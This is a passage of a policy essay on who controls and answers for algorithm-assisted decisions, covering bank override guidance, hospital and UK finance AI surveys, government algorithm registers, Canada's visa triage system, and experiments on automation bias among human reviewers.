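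The OCC recommended separate rates for refusals above the cutoff score and approvals below it. It also objected to how some banks counted overrides. These banks sent everyone who scored within a band, say from 190 to 210, to an analyst, and counted as overrides only the decisions outside the band that went against the model. Such a bank could report almost no overrides even though an analyst decided every marginal case. Its count would leave out the cases most relevant to finding out where people made decisions. The OCC recommended using the upper score as the cutoff for the analysis.

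#### The case for limiting overrides

The best argument for limiting overrides is fairness between applicants. If a bank decides by score alone, two applicants with the same score should get the same answer. If officers can make exceptions, they may do so more often for some groups than for others. The OCC therefore told examiners to pay particular attention to overrides, for example by comparing white applicants who got a loan through an exception with black applicants who had similar scores and were refused.

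The OCC's remedy was for banks to write clear guidelines on who may override a score and under what circumstances, and to train and supervise the staff who did so. The file would then show that an exception was possible and who had the authority to make it, which is the information an applicant needs. The guidelines would limit officers' discretion and also make them answer for how they used it, since they would have to be ready to explain to an examiner why one applicant got an exception and another did not.

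Some advice to banks was much more hostile to loan officers. Compliance Action, a newsletter for bank compliance staff, suggested in *Question & Answer* (1999) that an override rate of 5% or even less should trigger an audit. It said auditors should look for branches with unusual patterns, or for a single officer who "believes that he or she knows better than the system". If a disproportionate number of bad loans were ones the system had rejected, the newsletter took this as proof that the system was working and the officer's judgment was not.

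The test is unfair to the officer because applicants whom the system rejects have low scores and are already more likely to default. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of them will default, compared with 3% of the applicants it approves. An officer approves some of the rejected applicants, and 6% of those default. The officer does poorly on the test because these loans default twice as often as ordinary ones, even though they default less often than the model predicted. The test also can't assess an officer's decision to refuse someone the system would have approved, because there is no loan to track.

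#### From the 2011 text to the 2026 text

In their 2011 guidance, the OCC and the Federal Reserve put less blame on staff and treated overrides as evidence that a model had limitations or was "not performing as intended". They advised banks to document overrides, examine the reasons for them and track the results. They said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant the model needed revision.

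This is sensible advice for improving a model. If officers keep approving nurses whose irregular shift pay the software mishandles, the bank should correct the software, and every nurse will benefit. But an override rate of zero would then suggest a good model, when it could also mean that officers had no power to disagree. Neither the 1997 bulletin nor the 2011 guidance treats overrides as a sign that people control decisions.

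The 2026 guidance does not discuss overrides in its sections on model use, validation, monitoring and governance. The Federal Reserve does recommend feedback from a model's users, and notes that business managers may question a model when its results are unexpected. It also mentions "overlays", adjustments to a model that no longer performs as expected. A manager's complaint can lead to a better model later, but it does not change the decision for a current applicant, as an override does.

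On the day the new guidance came out, the OCC withdrew the 2011 text and the 1997 bulletin, including the appendix. This removed the advice to record overrides by reason and to write down who may make them. Banks can still do both, and the ban on discrimination gives them a reason to. The withdrawal may even help some applicants, since the OCC no longer recommends that banks set a maximum override rate, and a maximum can discourage officers from using their judgement. But outsiders now have less reason to assume that a bank keeps a record of who could change a credit decision.

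### Who evaluates the software in hospitals

American hospitals have no close equivalent to the bank guidance. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), by analysts at a federal office, reports the results of an American Hospital Association survey of what hospitals do. Predictive AI here means software that classifies patients or scores their risk, for example of missing an appointment or developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It includes older statistical models as well as machine learning.

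The association invited the chief executive of every American hospital to take part between April and September 2024, and asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer, answer the questions. The analysts used the answers from non-federal acute care hospitals, 51% of which responded. They weighted the answers by characteristics such as size, ownership and region so that the types of hospital that responded less often would not be underrepresented.

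In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023. The association asked these hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated with their own data.

| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Any models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 74% | 21% |
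| After deployment | 58% | 20% | 79% | 18% |

The totals do not always add up because of rounding. The "any models" column includes hospitals that evaluated only one model, so a hospital that had tested its software for predicting missed appointments but never tested its sepsis alarm would still be part of the 82%. The share that evaluated all or most of their models is more informative. It rose between 2023 and 2024, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

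The requirement that hospitals use their own data also matters because a model that works well for a supplier's other customers may work less well for their own patients. Four in five hospitals that used predictive AI got some of it from the company that supplied their health records system. Small institutions seem to check their models less often. Only 41% of independent hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system.

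Subtracting the other answers from 100% leaves about 3% of hospitals that said they had evaluated none of their models for accuracy, and about 5% that said so for bias. Far more did not know whether they had, including one in five for bias, even though the association had asked that the best-informed person at each hospital respond. Some of these hospitals may have evaluated their models in a department that the chief information officer rarely hears from.

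The results are also uncertain because 49% of hospitals did not respond. Weighting can correct for these hospitals being smaller or more rural, but not for the possibility that hospitals with weak oversight avoid surveys about it. If the hospitals that didn't respond used predictive AI just as often, but only 60% of those using it evaluated it for accuracy, the true figure for all hospitals using it would be about 71% instead of 82%.

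#### Accountable for evaluating models

In 2024 the association also asked, for the first time, "Who in your hospital or health care system is accountable for evaluating models?" Hospitals could tick several answers. The most common was a committee or task force for predictive AI (66%), followed by division or department leaders (60%), another committee such as one for clinical decision support (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Only 3% of hospitals ticked none of these, while 74% ticked more than one and 13% ticked all five.

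The 97% figure concerns who has to evaluate hospitals' predictive AI models, which is different from who is accountable for decisions made with them. The doctor or nurse who treats the patient is not in the list of answers, unless they also lead the department or sit on a committee. Suppose the software gives a patient a low risk of sepsis, the night staff decide not to call a doctor, and the patient is in intensive care by morning. The committee can report what share of sepsis cases the model detects. Someone else has to explain why nobody examined this patient, whether the nurse was free to ignore the score, and what the family can do about it.

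Chang and colleagues compare the hospitals' arrangements with good practice in finance, where the staff who run a model, the risk managers and the internal auditors form three lines of defence. The comparison is a reasonable argument for involving several bodies, because a committee may catch what a department overlooks. But the three lines work because each has a different task, and a hospital that named four bodies did not have to say how they divide the work or who decides if they disagree. All four might check carefully, or each might assume that another has done the checking. The 23% of hospitals that named only one body may have weaker checks, but they know which body to ask.

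The survey's questions about predictive AI did not cover whether doctors can depart from a recommendation, how often they do so, or whether patients can have a decision reviewed. A hospital could therefore give the best possible answer to every question on evaluation without revealing who controls a patient's care.

### Accountable persons in British finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, have asked about responsibility for AI more directly. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms described their systems. Firms that used AI monitored it most often with accuracy and related measures (88% of them), operational efficiency (74%) and robustness (72%).

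The firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, and that decisions were fully automated in 2%. These percentages are based on the number of uses, so a credit model that handles a million applications counts the same as a tool that three employees try out in the legal department. The 2% could therefore account for a tiny share of all decisions or a very large one.

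The figures also depend on how each firm applied the Bank's published definitions to its own software. A bank that viewed its software the way HMRC views its data match could truthfully report no automated decision-making, even if its staff almost always followed the software.

Of the firms using AI, 84% reported having one or more people accountable for their AI framework, meaning the firm's overall arrangements for AI. Firms were also asked who was accountable for uses of AI and their outputs, which is closer to accountability for individual decisions. In response, 72% of firms named executive leadership, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business staff who use the systems. Most firms named three or more people or bodies.

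Despite this apparently good result, a customer who asks who is responsible for a refusal may not get a clear answer. The executive may have approved the system, the data scientist built it and the branch manager used it, and each can reasonably point to the others. This is the problem of many hands, except that the firm has listed everyone involved. The list would be more useful if it also recorded what each person could change. A separate British regime makes senior managers personally responsible for areas of a firm's business. This may help at the top, but the survey's percentages do not show how firms connect that responsibility to individual decisions.

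#### How well the firms understand their systems

Of firms using or planning to use AI, 34% said they completely understood the technologies they had, and 46% said they partly understood them. The Bank attributed the difference largely to software from outside suppliers. Even if every firm with complete understanding had an accountable person, about 45% of firms using AI would have an accountable person but not completely understand the technology.

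An executive can answer for a system without being able to explain every calculation, just as a hospital director answers for surgery she could not perform. But if the supplier understands the system and the bank's executive is responsible for it, the arrangement may fail the tracing condition for meaningful human control, even though the bank's governance chart names someone for each role.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in the series, came out in October. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Legal 500 cautions that the mix of firms and the questions had changed, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector.

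The new survey covers AI agents, which 80% of the firms had deployed. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that most agents recommended actions and left the decision to a person. Only 2% of firms had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting future plans. The 2024 survey also reported a figure of 2%, but that was the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, so the matching figures do not mean that nothing had changed.

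A person who decides after seeing an agent's recommendation may still have little control over the decision. "Decision support" describes how a firm designed the process, and a survey of firms cannot establish how often that person disagrees with the recommendation.

Dependence on outside suppliers has made AI systems harder for firms to understand. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey and 53% of those that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. This suggests that many firms would have to ask a supplier before they could explain a decision to a customer or a court. The 24% is not comparable with the 34% from 2024, because the earlier question covered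 all of a firm's AI.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants thought that the traditional emphasis on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer realistic for the most complex AI, and that firms should rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Participants also questioned whether keeping a human in the loop was still workable with AI agents.

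They have a point, since a firm can test whether a system treats similar customers alike even if nobody can follow its calculations. A regulator might learn more from those tests than from an executive's confident explanation. But relying on outcomes would give performance metrics even more weight. The firm would still have to decide who sets the limits and who can help a customer when the system stays within those limits but treats the customer wrongly.

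The FCA has also observed how firms behave in tests, which provides some check on what they say about themselves. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator found many firms still under-investing in governance. One firm had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed systems before launch. Others had added governance only after deployment, or had not adapted their monitoring when the systems changed. The report gives no numbers, so its findings cannot be compared directly with the 84% of firms that have an accountable person. The two findings are compatible, because a firm that appointed an accountable person a year after its software began refusing customers could still truthfully report having one.

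## What government registers and impact assessments disclose

The surveys of banks and hospitals give percentages for whole groups of institutions, so a refused customer cannot use them to learn about one lender. Some governments publish documents about individual systems. A register lists the systems that agencies use, with a short entry for each. In an impact assessment, an agency sets out a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, usually before using it. A person refused a visa or a benefit could in principle learn from these documents who decides such cases, who can overturn a decision and how often decisions are overturned.

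### Finding out whether an agency automates decisions

None of this helps a citizen who doesn't know that software was involved. In October 2025 the OAIC, the office of Australia's information commissioner, checked whether a member of the public could find out, with fairly simple searches, that an agency was automating decisions. Its staff identified 64 statutes that allow computer programs to make official decisions, and 23 agencies with this power. They then searched each agency's website, AI statement and plan for publishing information.

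All 23 agencies had published the plans that freedom of information law requires, but only four (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions. Another nine mentioned automated decisions, for example in a data strategy, without confirming that they made them, and ten did not mention the subject.

These 19 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency can have the power to automate decisions and never use it. The OAIC looked for outside evidence of automated decisions, such as news articles and submissions. Its summary lists two agencies that probably automated decisions without disclosing it, but its detailed results list three. One of them stated online that it did not use AI in decision-making without human oversight, yet software calculated the fees in its online portal. The statement could still be true, because a fee calculator need not involve AI. The OAIC therefore recommended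 that agencies disclose every type of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning.

The four agencies that disclosed their use of automation gave useful details. The Department of Veterans' Affairs listed the services that might involve automation and the laws that allowed it. The health department described who authorises automated decisions, which comes closest to identifying a decision owner. But none of the four explained clearly how it used automation in practice, and none of the 23 agencies had published a policy on using it. One agency referred to such a policy, but the reviewers could not find it on the agency's website.

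The agencies have a partial excuse, because the OAIC's guidelines did not tell them they had to publish this information. The office plans to change that. Australian law also gives people some protection against unpublished rules, although a person has to discover the rule to use it. An agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule.

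### What the registers ask for

The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools that 19 city agencies reported using in 2025, up from 55 a year earlier. Agencies must list a tool if it uses machine learning or similar data analysis, helps to make decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits or safety. After public meetings in Queens libraries, the office began asking agencies how autonomous each tool was and how often they used it.

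Suppose a family receives support from the city's child welfare agency and hopes for one of 100 housing vouchers. The family could learn from the list that a model ranks families every month by their risk of applying for a homeless shelter. The agency describes the tool's autonomy as "informative" and explains that a service provider meets each family and that vouchers depend on the provider's findings. The family would therefore know roughly at what point people make the decision. But the entry lists a division instead of a responsible official, and omits how often providers depart from the ranking and where to complain. The agency gives the number of past cases it used to train and test the model, but not the accuracy of the model's predictions.

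The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) addresses responsibility more directly by having each record identify a senior responsible owner, who is accountable for the tool. HMRC's Child Benefit check had no such owner. The guidance recommends publishing a team's email address instead of an individual's, partly because people change jobs. This is sensible, and a claimant may get a faster answer from a team. But like a bank's model owner, the senior responsible owner may have no power over a particular claim.

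The standard also covers what people do with a tool's output. The UK Government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, an early list of the standard's fields, has a mandatory field for the decisions people take in the process, including options for human review. Other fields cover staff training, appeals, and the information the tool gives the decision-maker. Most teams need only three to five hours to write a record once they have gathered the information.

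Canada's federal register is much larger. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), 42 institutions listed more than 400 systems, some of them still experimental. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in *Bureaucratic Silences*. The fields that agencies fill in include each system's description, users, developer, data sources and results. Many agencies use the results field to describe expected gains in efficiency, such as at least halving the time an analysis takes.

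The main fields compare as follows.

| Information | New York City | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy, and cost or time saved | No separate field | Can appear among the reasons for using the tool | Can appear among the results |
| Accountable official | Division only | Senior responsible owner | Organisation only |
| Override data | Level of autonomy, but no override rate | Human decisions and review options, but no override rate | No separate field |
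| Appeal route | No separate field | Yes | No separate field |

A citizen can therefore learn from a British record who is accountable for a tool and who can review a decision. The other two registers mostly identify an organisation. An agency could fill in every field in the table without disclosing how often its staff change the software's output.

Canadian border officers use a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags. A traveller reading the entry could not tell whether a flag suggests a search or requires one. The researchers studied only what agencies had published, so officers may have detailed instructions that the entry omits.

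A register's definitions also determine which systems people can look up. Canadian immigration officers process visa applications with Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel. Lawyers have criticised Chinook for years, but the register does not list it by name. The immigration department says Chinook is not AI. The British definition is broader because the guidance gives more weight to how an agency uses a tool than to how complex it is.

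The Canadian government is revising its register. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, law professor Teresa Scassa suggested recording whether a system has human oversight and at what point in the process. The government promised a second version by the end of 2026 in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026). It has committed to a register that covers accountability arrangements and measures of success, which could fill some of the gaps in the table.

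### What impact assessments add

Canadian federal agencies also have to assess the impact of many automated decision systems. An assessment can give a citizen more practical help than a register entry. For example, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance model, the agency explains that the model identifies claims for which a recalculation would not change the benefit. Staff check some of these claims at random, and if a claimant asks about their file, an officer does the recalculation.

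Such documents are hard to find, however. Das and colleagues cite a count by the Starling Centre at Western University in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment. Some of the other tools may not have needed one. In *Uses of technology across the department*, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) marks the assessment as "Not required" for several tools that assign applications to officers, because they neither make nor recommend a decision. IRCC's system for electronic travel authorisations, which gives some applicants final approval by itself, has no assessment either, because IRCC built it before the requirement existed.

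### Canada's visa triage system

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published an assessment of its system for visitor visa applications from abroad. The software separates routine applications from complex ones and approves the eligibility of the routine applicants. An officer then checks these applicants for criminal records and security risks, and makes the final decision. Complex applications go straight to an officer for a full review. The software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that officers can overturn the software's eligibility approvals.

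This design protects applicants, because a mistaken approval by the software does them no harm. At Agency A, the officer's overrides turned wrongful refusals into approvals, but a Canadian officer who overrides the visa software takes away an approval. A high override rate in Canada would therefore not mean that officers were protecting applicants from the software's mistakes.

#### Performance in the assessment and the peer review

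*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's assessment and an outside review of the system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it. Most offer a fixed set of answers, and only nine of the risk questions ask for a longer explanation. IRCC's answers gave the system an overall impact rating of "moderate", the second of four levels. The department judged that the system had little or no impact on people's rights and freedoms, partly because it automates only approvals.

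IRCC also answered that the algorithm was not difficult to interpret, but gave little detail about what information it used or how it measured complexity. The department was more specific about speed, reporting in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, that the system allowed non-complex files to be assessed for eligibility 87% faster. This figure covers only the eligibility step for non-complex files, so an applicant with a complex file can't use it to estimate how long a decision will take.

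Canada's National Research Council carried out the outside review in 2018. The reviewers praised IRCC's use of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests, because people can follow how it works. They also examined how the department dealt with the small share of refusals in its data, since a model that approved everyone would look accurate on such data. They recommended trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain.

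The review was a serious check on the model, but it hardly addressed how officers reached their decisions. It also predates Canada's directive on automated decisions, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) warns that it does not cover everything in the directive.

#### Why officers do not see the rules

Officers do not know the rules the software uses to sort or approve applications, and do not receive its analysis. IRCC presents this as a safeguard for their independence. In its assessment of another triage tool, IRCC (2023) explained more fully that it wanted to prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It trained officers not to let the sorting influence them, and told them in the manual that the groups were not a guide to risk.

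New York's child welfare agency takes a similar precaution. A model selects about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year for an extra quality check, but the agency does not show the scores to the staff who investigate or check the cases. Staff in both places therefore have to judge the file itself.

An officer who doesn't know why the software called a file complex cannot easily spot a mistake in the sorting or explain it to the applicant. The people who maintain the rules control how long the applicant may have to wait for the officer's visa decision.

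Some lawyers doubt that hiding the rules is enough to protect officers' judgement. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers look for reasons to refuse an application once the system has flagged it as high-risk. But she has seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. Officers may rarely see such flags, or may see them without recording them. She also cites internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. If so, lack of time could limit their control over decisions more than not knowing the rules does.

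IRCC checks the software's approvals by sending a percentage of the applications selected for automatic approval to officers for a full review. Like the random checks in American unemployment insurance, this can reveal errors that nobody has complained about. But it samples only approvals, so it cannot find people whom officers wrongly refused. In its briefing, the department did not disclose the percentage reviewed or how often officers disagreed with the software.

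#### How applicants understood the result

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read the roughly 160 posts (about 5% of the total) in the three groups specifically about visitor visas. They do not claim that the posts represent all applicants, and people whose applications went smoothly probably had less reason to write.

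Many of the applicants were trying to work out what IRCC wanted. One described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, partly because of his finances. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and the applicant asked, "Is this not enough?" Other users suggested proving property ownership or getting a letter from an employer. Some asked whether a US visa would speed things up, or whether to apply alone or with their family.

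Others compared waiting times. One user wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390, and another had received a decision after 270 days. For a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth, a delay could matter as much as a refusal. In its assessment, IRCC describes the system's effects as moderate and reversible, but a visa that arrives after the birth cannot make up for the parents' absence.

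None of these posts proves that the software caused a refusal or a delay. Officers make all the refusals, so a vague refusal letter may be due to officers explaining their decisions poorly. Applicants also rarely mentioned the algorithm. But they relied on strangers to guess how much money they should have in the bank, even though IRCC and its reviewers could follow the decision tree. This is evidence against the idea that an interpretable model makes decisions understandable to the people affected.

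An applicant who read all of IRCC's documents would learn that an officer makes the final decision, but not which officer. IRCC told New Canadian Media that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider. They can also go to the Federal Court. The lawyer Yameena Ansari points out that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted their file, and that the records they can request contain no simple note saying whether the software sorted it. An applicant who waits a year because of a sorting error may have no refusal to appeal.

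### Records that agencies keep to themselves

Agencies can reply that their internal records contain much more than they publish. According to IRCC's assessment, the department keeps audit trails, logs every change to the system and records when people override it. Many of these records are not public. IRCC says it keeps the sorting rules internal to prevent fraud, because applicants who knew what made a file look routine could write their applications to match. British guidance also makes allowances for fraud detection and recommends that agencies complete a record even when they cannot publish any of it.

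This is a reasonable defence of secret rules, and accountability does not require every record to be public, because an auditor or a court can demand an account on the public's behalf. But the danger of fraud does not justify keeping totals secret. If IRCC published how many approvals officers had overturned in a year, a dishonest applicant would learn nothing about how to get approved. In its guidance, the UK Government similarly suggests that an agency may be able to describe a tool's role in the wider decision process even if it has to withhold technical details.

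Agencies' claims about the quality of their internal records are harder to verify. The OAIC did not ask any of the 23 agencies for these records. The Canadian visa researchers worked from published documents, and the National Research Council mainly examined the model. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has looked at whether the triage system produces uneven outcomes across groups.

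The National Audit Office saw HMRC's internal records on the Child Benefit suspensions, and these records only partly support the agencies' reply. They showed how HMRC came to move the payroll check, which no parent could have learned from a public register, but did not show how long families waited for their payments to resume.

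## Experiments on human reviewers and on blame

At Agency A, the officer who checks refusals reverses 50 of the 300 wrong ones. The agency's figures cannot show whether she would catch more if she read each claim before seeing the software's answer, or whether having to defend her decisions to an appeal panel makes her more careful. Experimenters can study such questions because they plant the wrong outputs and know how many there are to find.

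### How experiments measure automation bias

In the standard design, people judge some cases alone, some with correct advice from software and some with wrong advice. Automation bias is the drop in their accuracy from judging alone to judging with wrong advice. Suppose a nurse is right 80% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The wrong advice lowers her accuracy by 20 percentage points. A study that compared only the two kinds of advice would find a gap of 30 points, because it would also count the 10 points she gains from correct advice.

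Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction, as when a caseworker stops a benefit because of a false match. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a nurse doesn't examine a patient because the sepsis alarm never went off.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on both kinds of error with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students had to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch a set of gauges and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and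 map were always accurate.

The table gives the average number of correct responses. Three of the four figures for events the aid got wrong are six minus the students' errors, and the fourth, 6.0, is what remains of the unaided group's total.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
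| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for the students without it, and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still scored five points higher overall, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would have called the aid a success.

The students who had the aid did better on average because it was right much more often than it was wrong. Compared with the other students, they got about 13 more events right for every 100 that the aid handled correctly, but about 52 fewer for every 100 that it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would raise average accuracy as long as it failed on less than about 20% of events, assuming the students kept relying on it to the same extent. Someone whose case was among the failures would still have been better off with a reviewer who had no aid.

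The students thought the aid missed more events than it did, estimating that it announced 81% of them when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among about 40 students, and those who were struggling may have relied on the aid more.

In a related experiment, professional experience did not stop pilots from acting on a false fire warning. Aviation Today (2000) reports that researchers reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire before a simulated flight. When the false warning appeared, nearly all of them shut down the engine, yet the same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that this warning was not enough to diagnose a fire. An agency therefore learns little from asking its reviewers whether they know they should check the software. IRCC told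 its visa officers that the software's groups were not a guide to risk, but officers could sincerely agree and still use the groups to judge risk.

#### Second reviewers and reminders

Adding another reviewer, as an agency might, made no significant difference to errors in Skitka's experiment with 144 students, who worked either alone or as a pilot and co-pilot. On average they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction did not significantly change either number, and neither did telling students in training that they must check each instruction.

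Teaching students about the two kinds of automation error did make them less likely to follow wrong instructions. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. The teaching had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because a missing instruction gives people nothing to check.

The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from a second reviewer, because it had only eight crews in each combination of crew size, training and prompt. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, although employees who countersign other people's decisions often have other work to do too.

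### Wrong advice to professionals

Doctors also make more mistakes when software gives them wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from just over 80% to about 45%. Some of the difference comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, so wrong suggestions did less harm than the full difference.

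Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they have checked the accuracy of at least one model on their own data. Such a check could show how often the software's suggestions are wrong, but not how often a radiologist would accept the wrong ones. A hospital would need both figures to estimate how many patients get a wrong diagnosis.

Algorithms used in courts usually give judges a risk score. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict what criminal defendants would do if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. They judged the score's accuracy poorly and responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people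 cannot reliably do what oversight policies ask of them.

Since then, researchers have also studied experienced staff, and have found some who follow software too little.

#### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if an applicant they had picked had solved more sums or repaid more money.

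The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. In one, 460 people chose on their own. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

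The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In an early summary, EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the study, said the professionals had "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice from software. Most of the professionals would have earned more money by always accepting the AI's choice.

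The professionals' choices nevertheless moved towards the AI's preferences. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and against Italians. A weak influence can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose that professionals working alone would choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman. An AI that changes only five of those choices, all in favour of men, would reduce the number of women chosen to 47.

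Frequent disagreement with software does not prove human control. The professionals rejected the AI's choice about 45% of the time even when the grades were two points apart, yet its bias still affected whom they picked. If a bank reported the same rejection rate, a regulator might well conclude that its staff were in charge.

The German and Italian professionals also tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and the fair AI did not remove this bias. Individual preferences influenced choices about as much with an AI as without one. So removing a reviewer who fails to correct the software's bias would also remove her own bias, and applicants could be better or worse off overall.

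In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they thought they should represent their employer's point of view, and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment paid participants for choosing productive workers and reliable borrowers, but gave them no financial reason to treat women or Italians fairly. Professionals who expected to defend their record on discrimination before a regulator might have chosen differently. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would at least let them see patterns they could not detect from a single decision.

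#### Learning from experience with a system

Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations over several rounds of working with it, even after an explanation of how it worked. But they also mention cases in which oversight worked, including one in which British child welfare experts corrected erroneous advice. One possible reason for the difference is that a social worker may know things about a family that are missing from the software's data, while a participant in an experiment usually knows only what is on the screen.

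Reviewers could become worse at catching errors as they gain experience with a system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his research on different forms of assistance. Formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers instead of helping people deliberate, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

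The article gives no sample or effect sizes, so it does not show how large the decline was. But if Spatola is right, an agency's processing times could improve for months while its reviewers get worse at spotting mistakes from lack of practice. Its accuracy might not fall until the software started to fail.

Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations, a common remedy for over-reliance, reduce it only under certain conditions. One is that using the explanation takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided. An explanation that takes five minutes to verify would do little to help a reviewer who has three minutes for each benefit claim.

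### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

The students in the first flight experiment filled in a questionnaire at the end but did not have to justify their errors to anyone, so Bovens would not have called them accountable. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that made participants answerable for different aspects of their performance. The monitoring task was similar, with an automated aid that could miss events or give wrong instructions. Participants answerable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. Skitka's training had reduced only commission errors.

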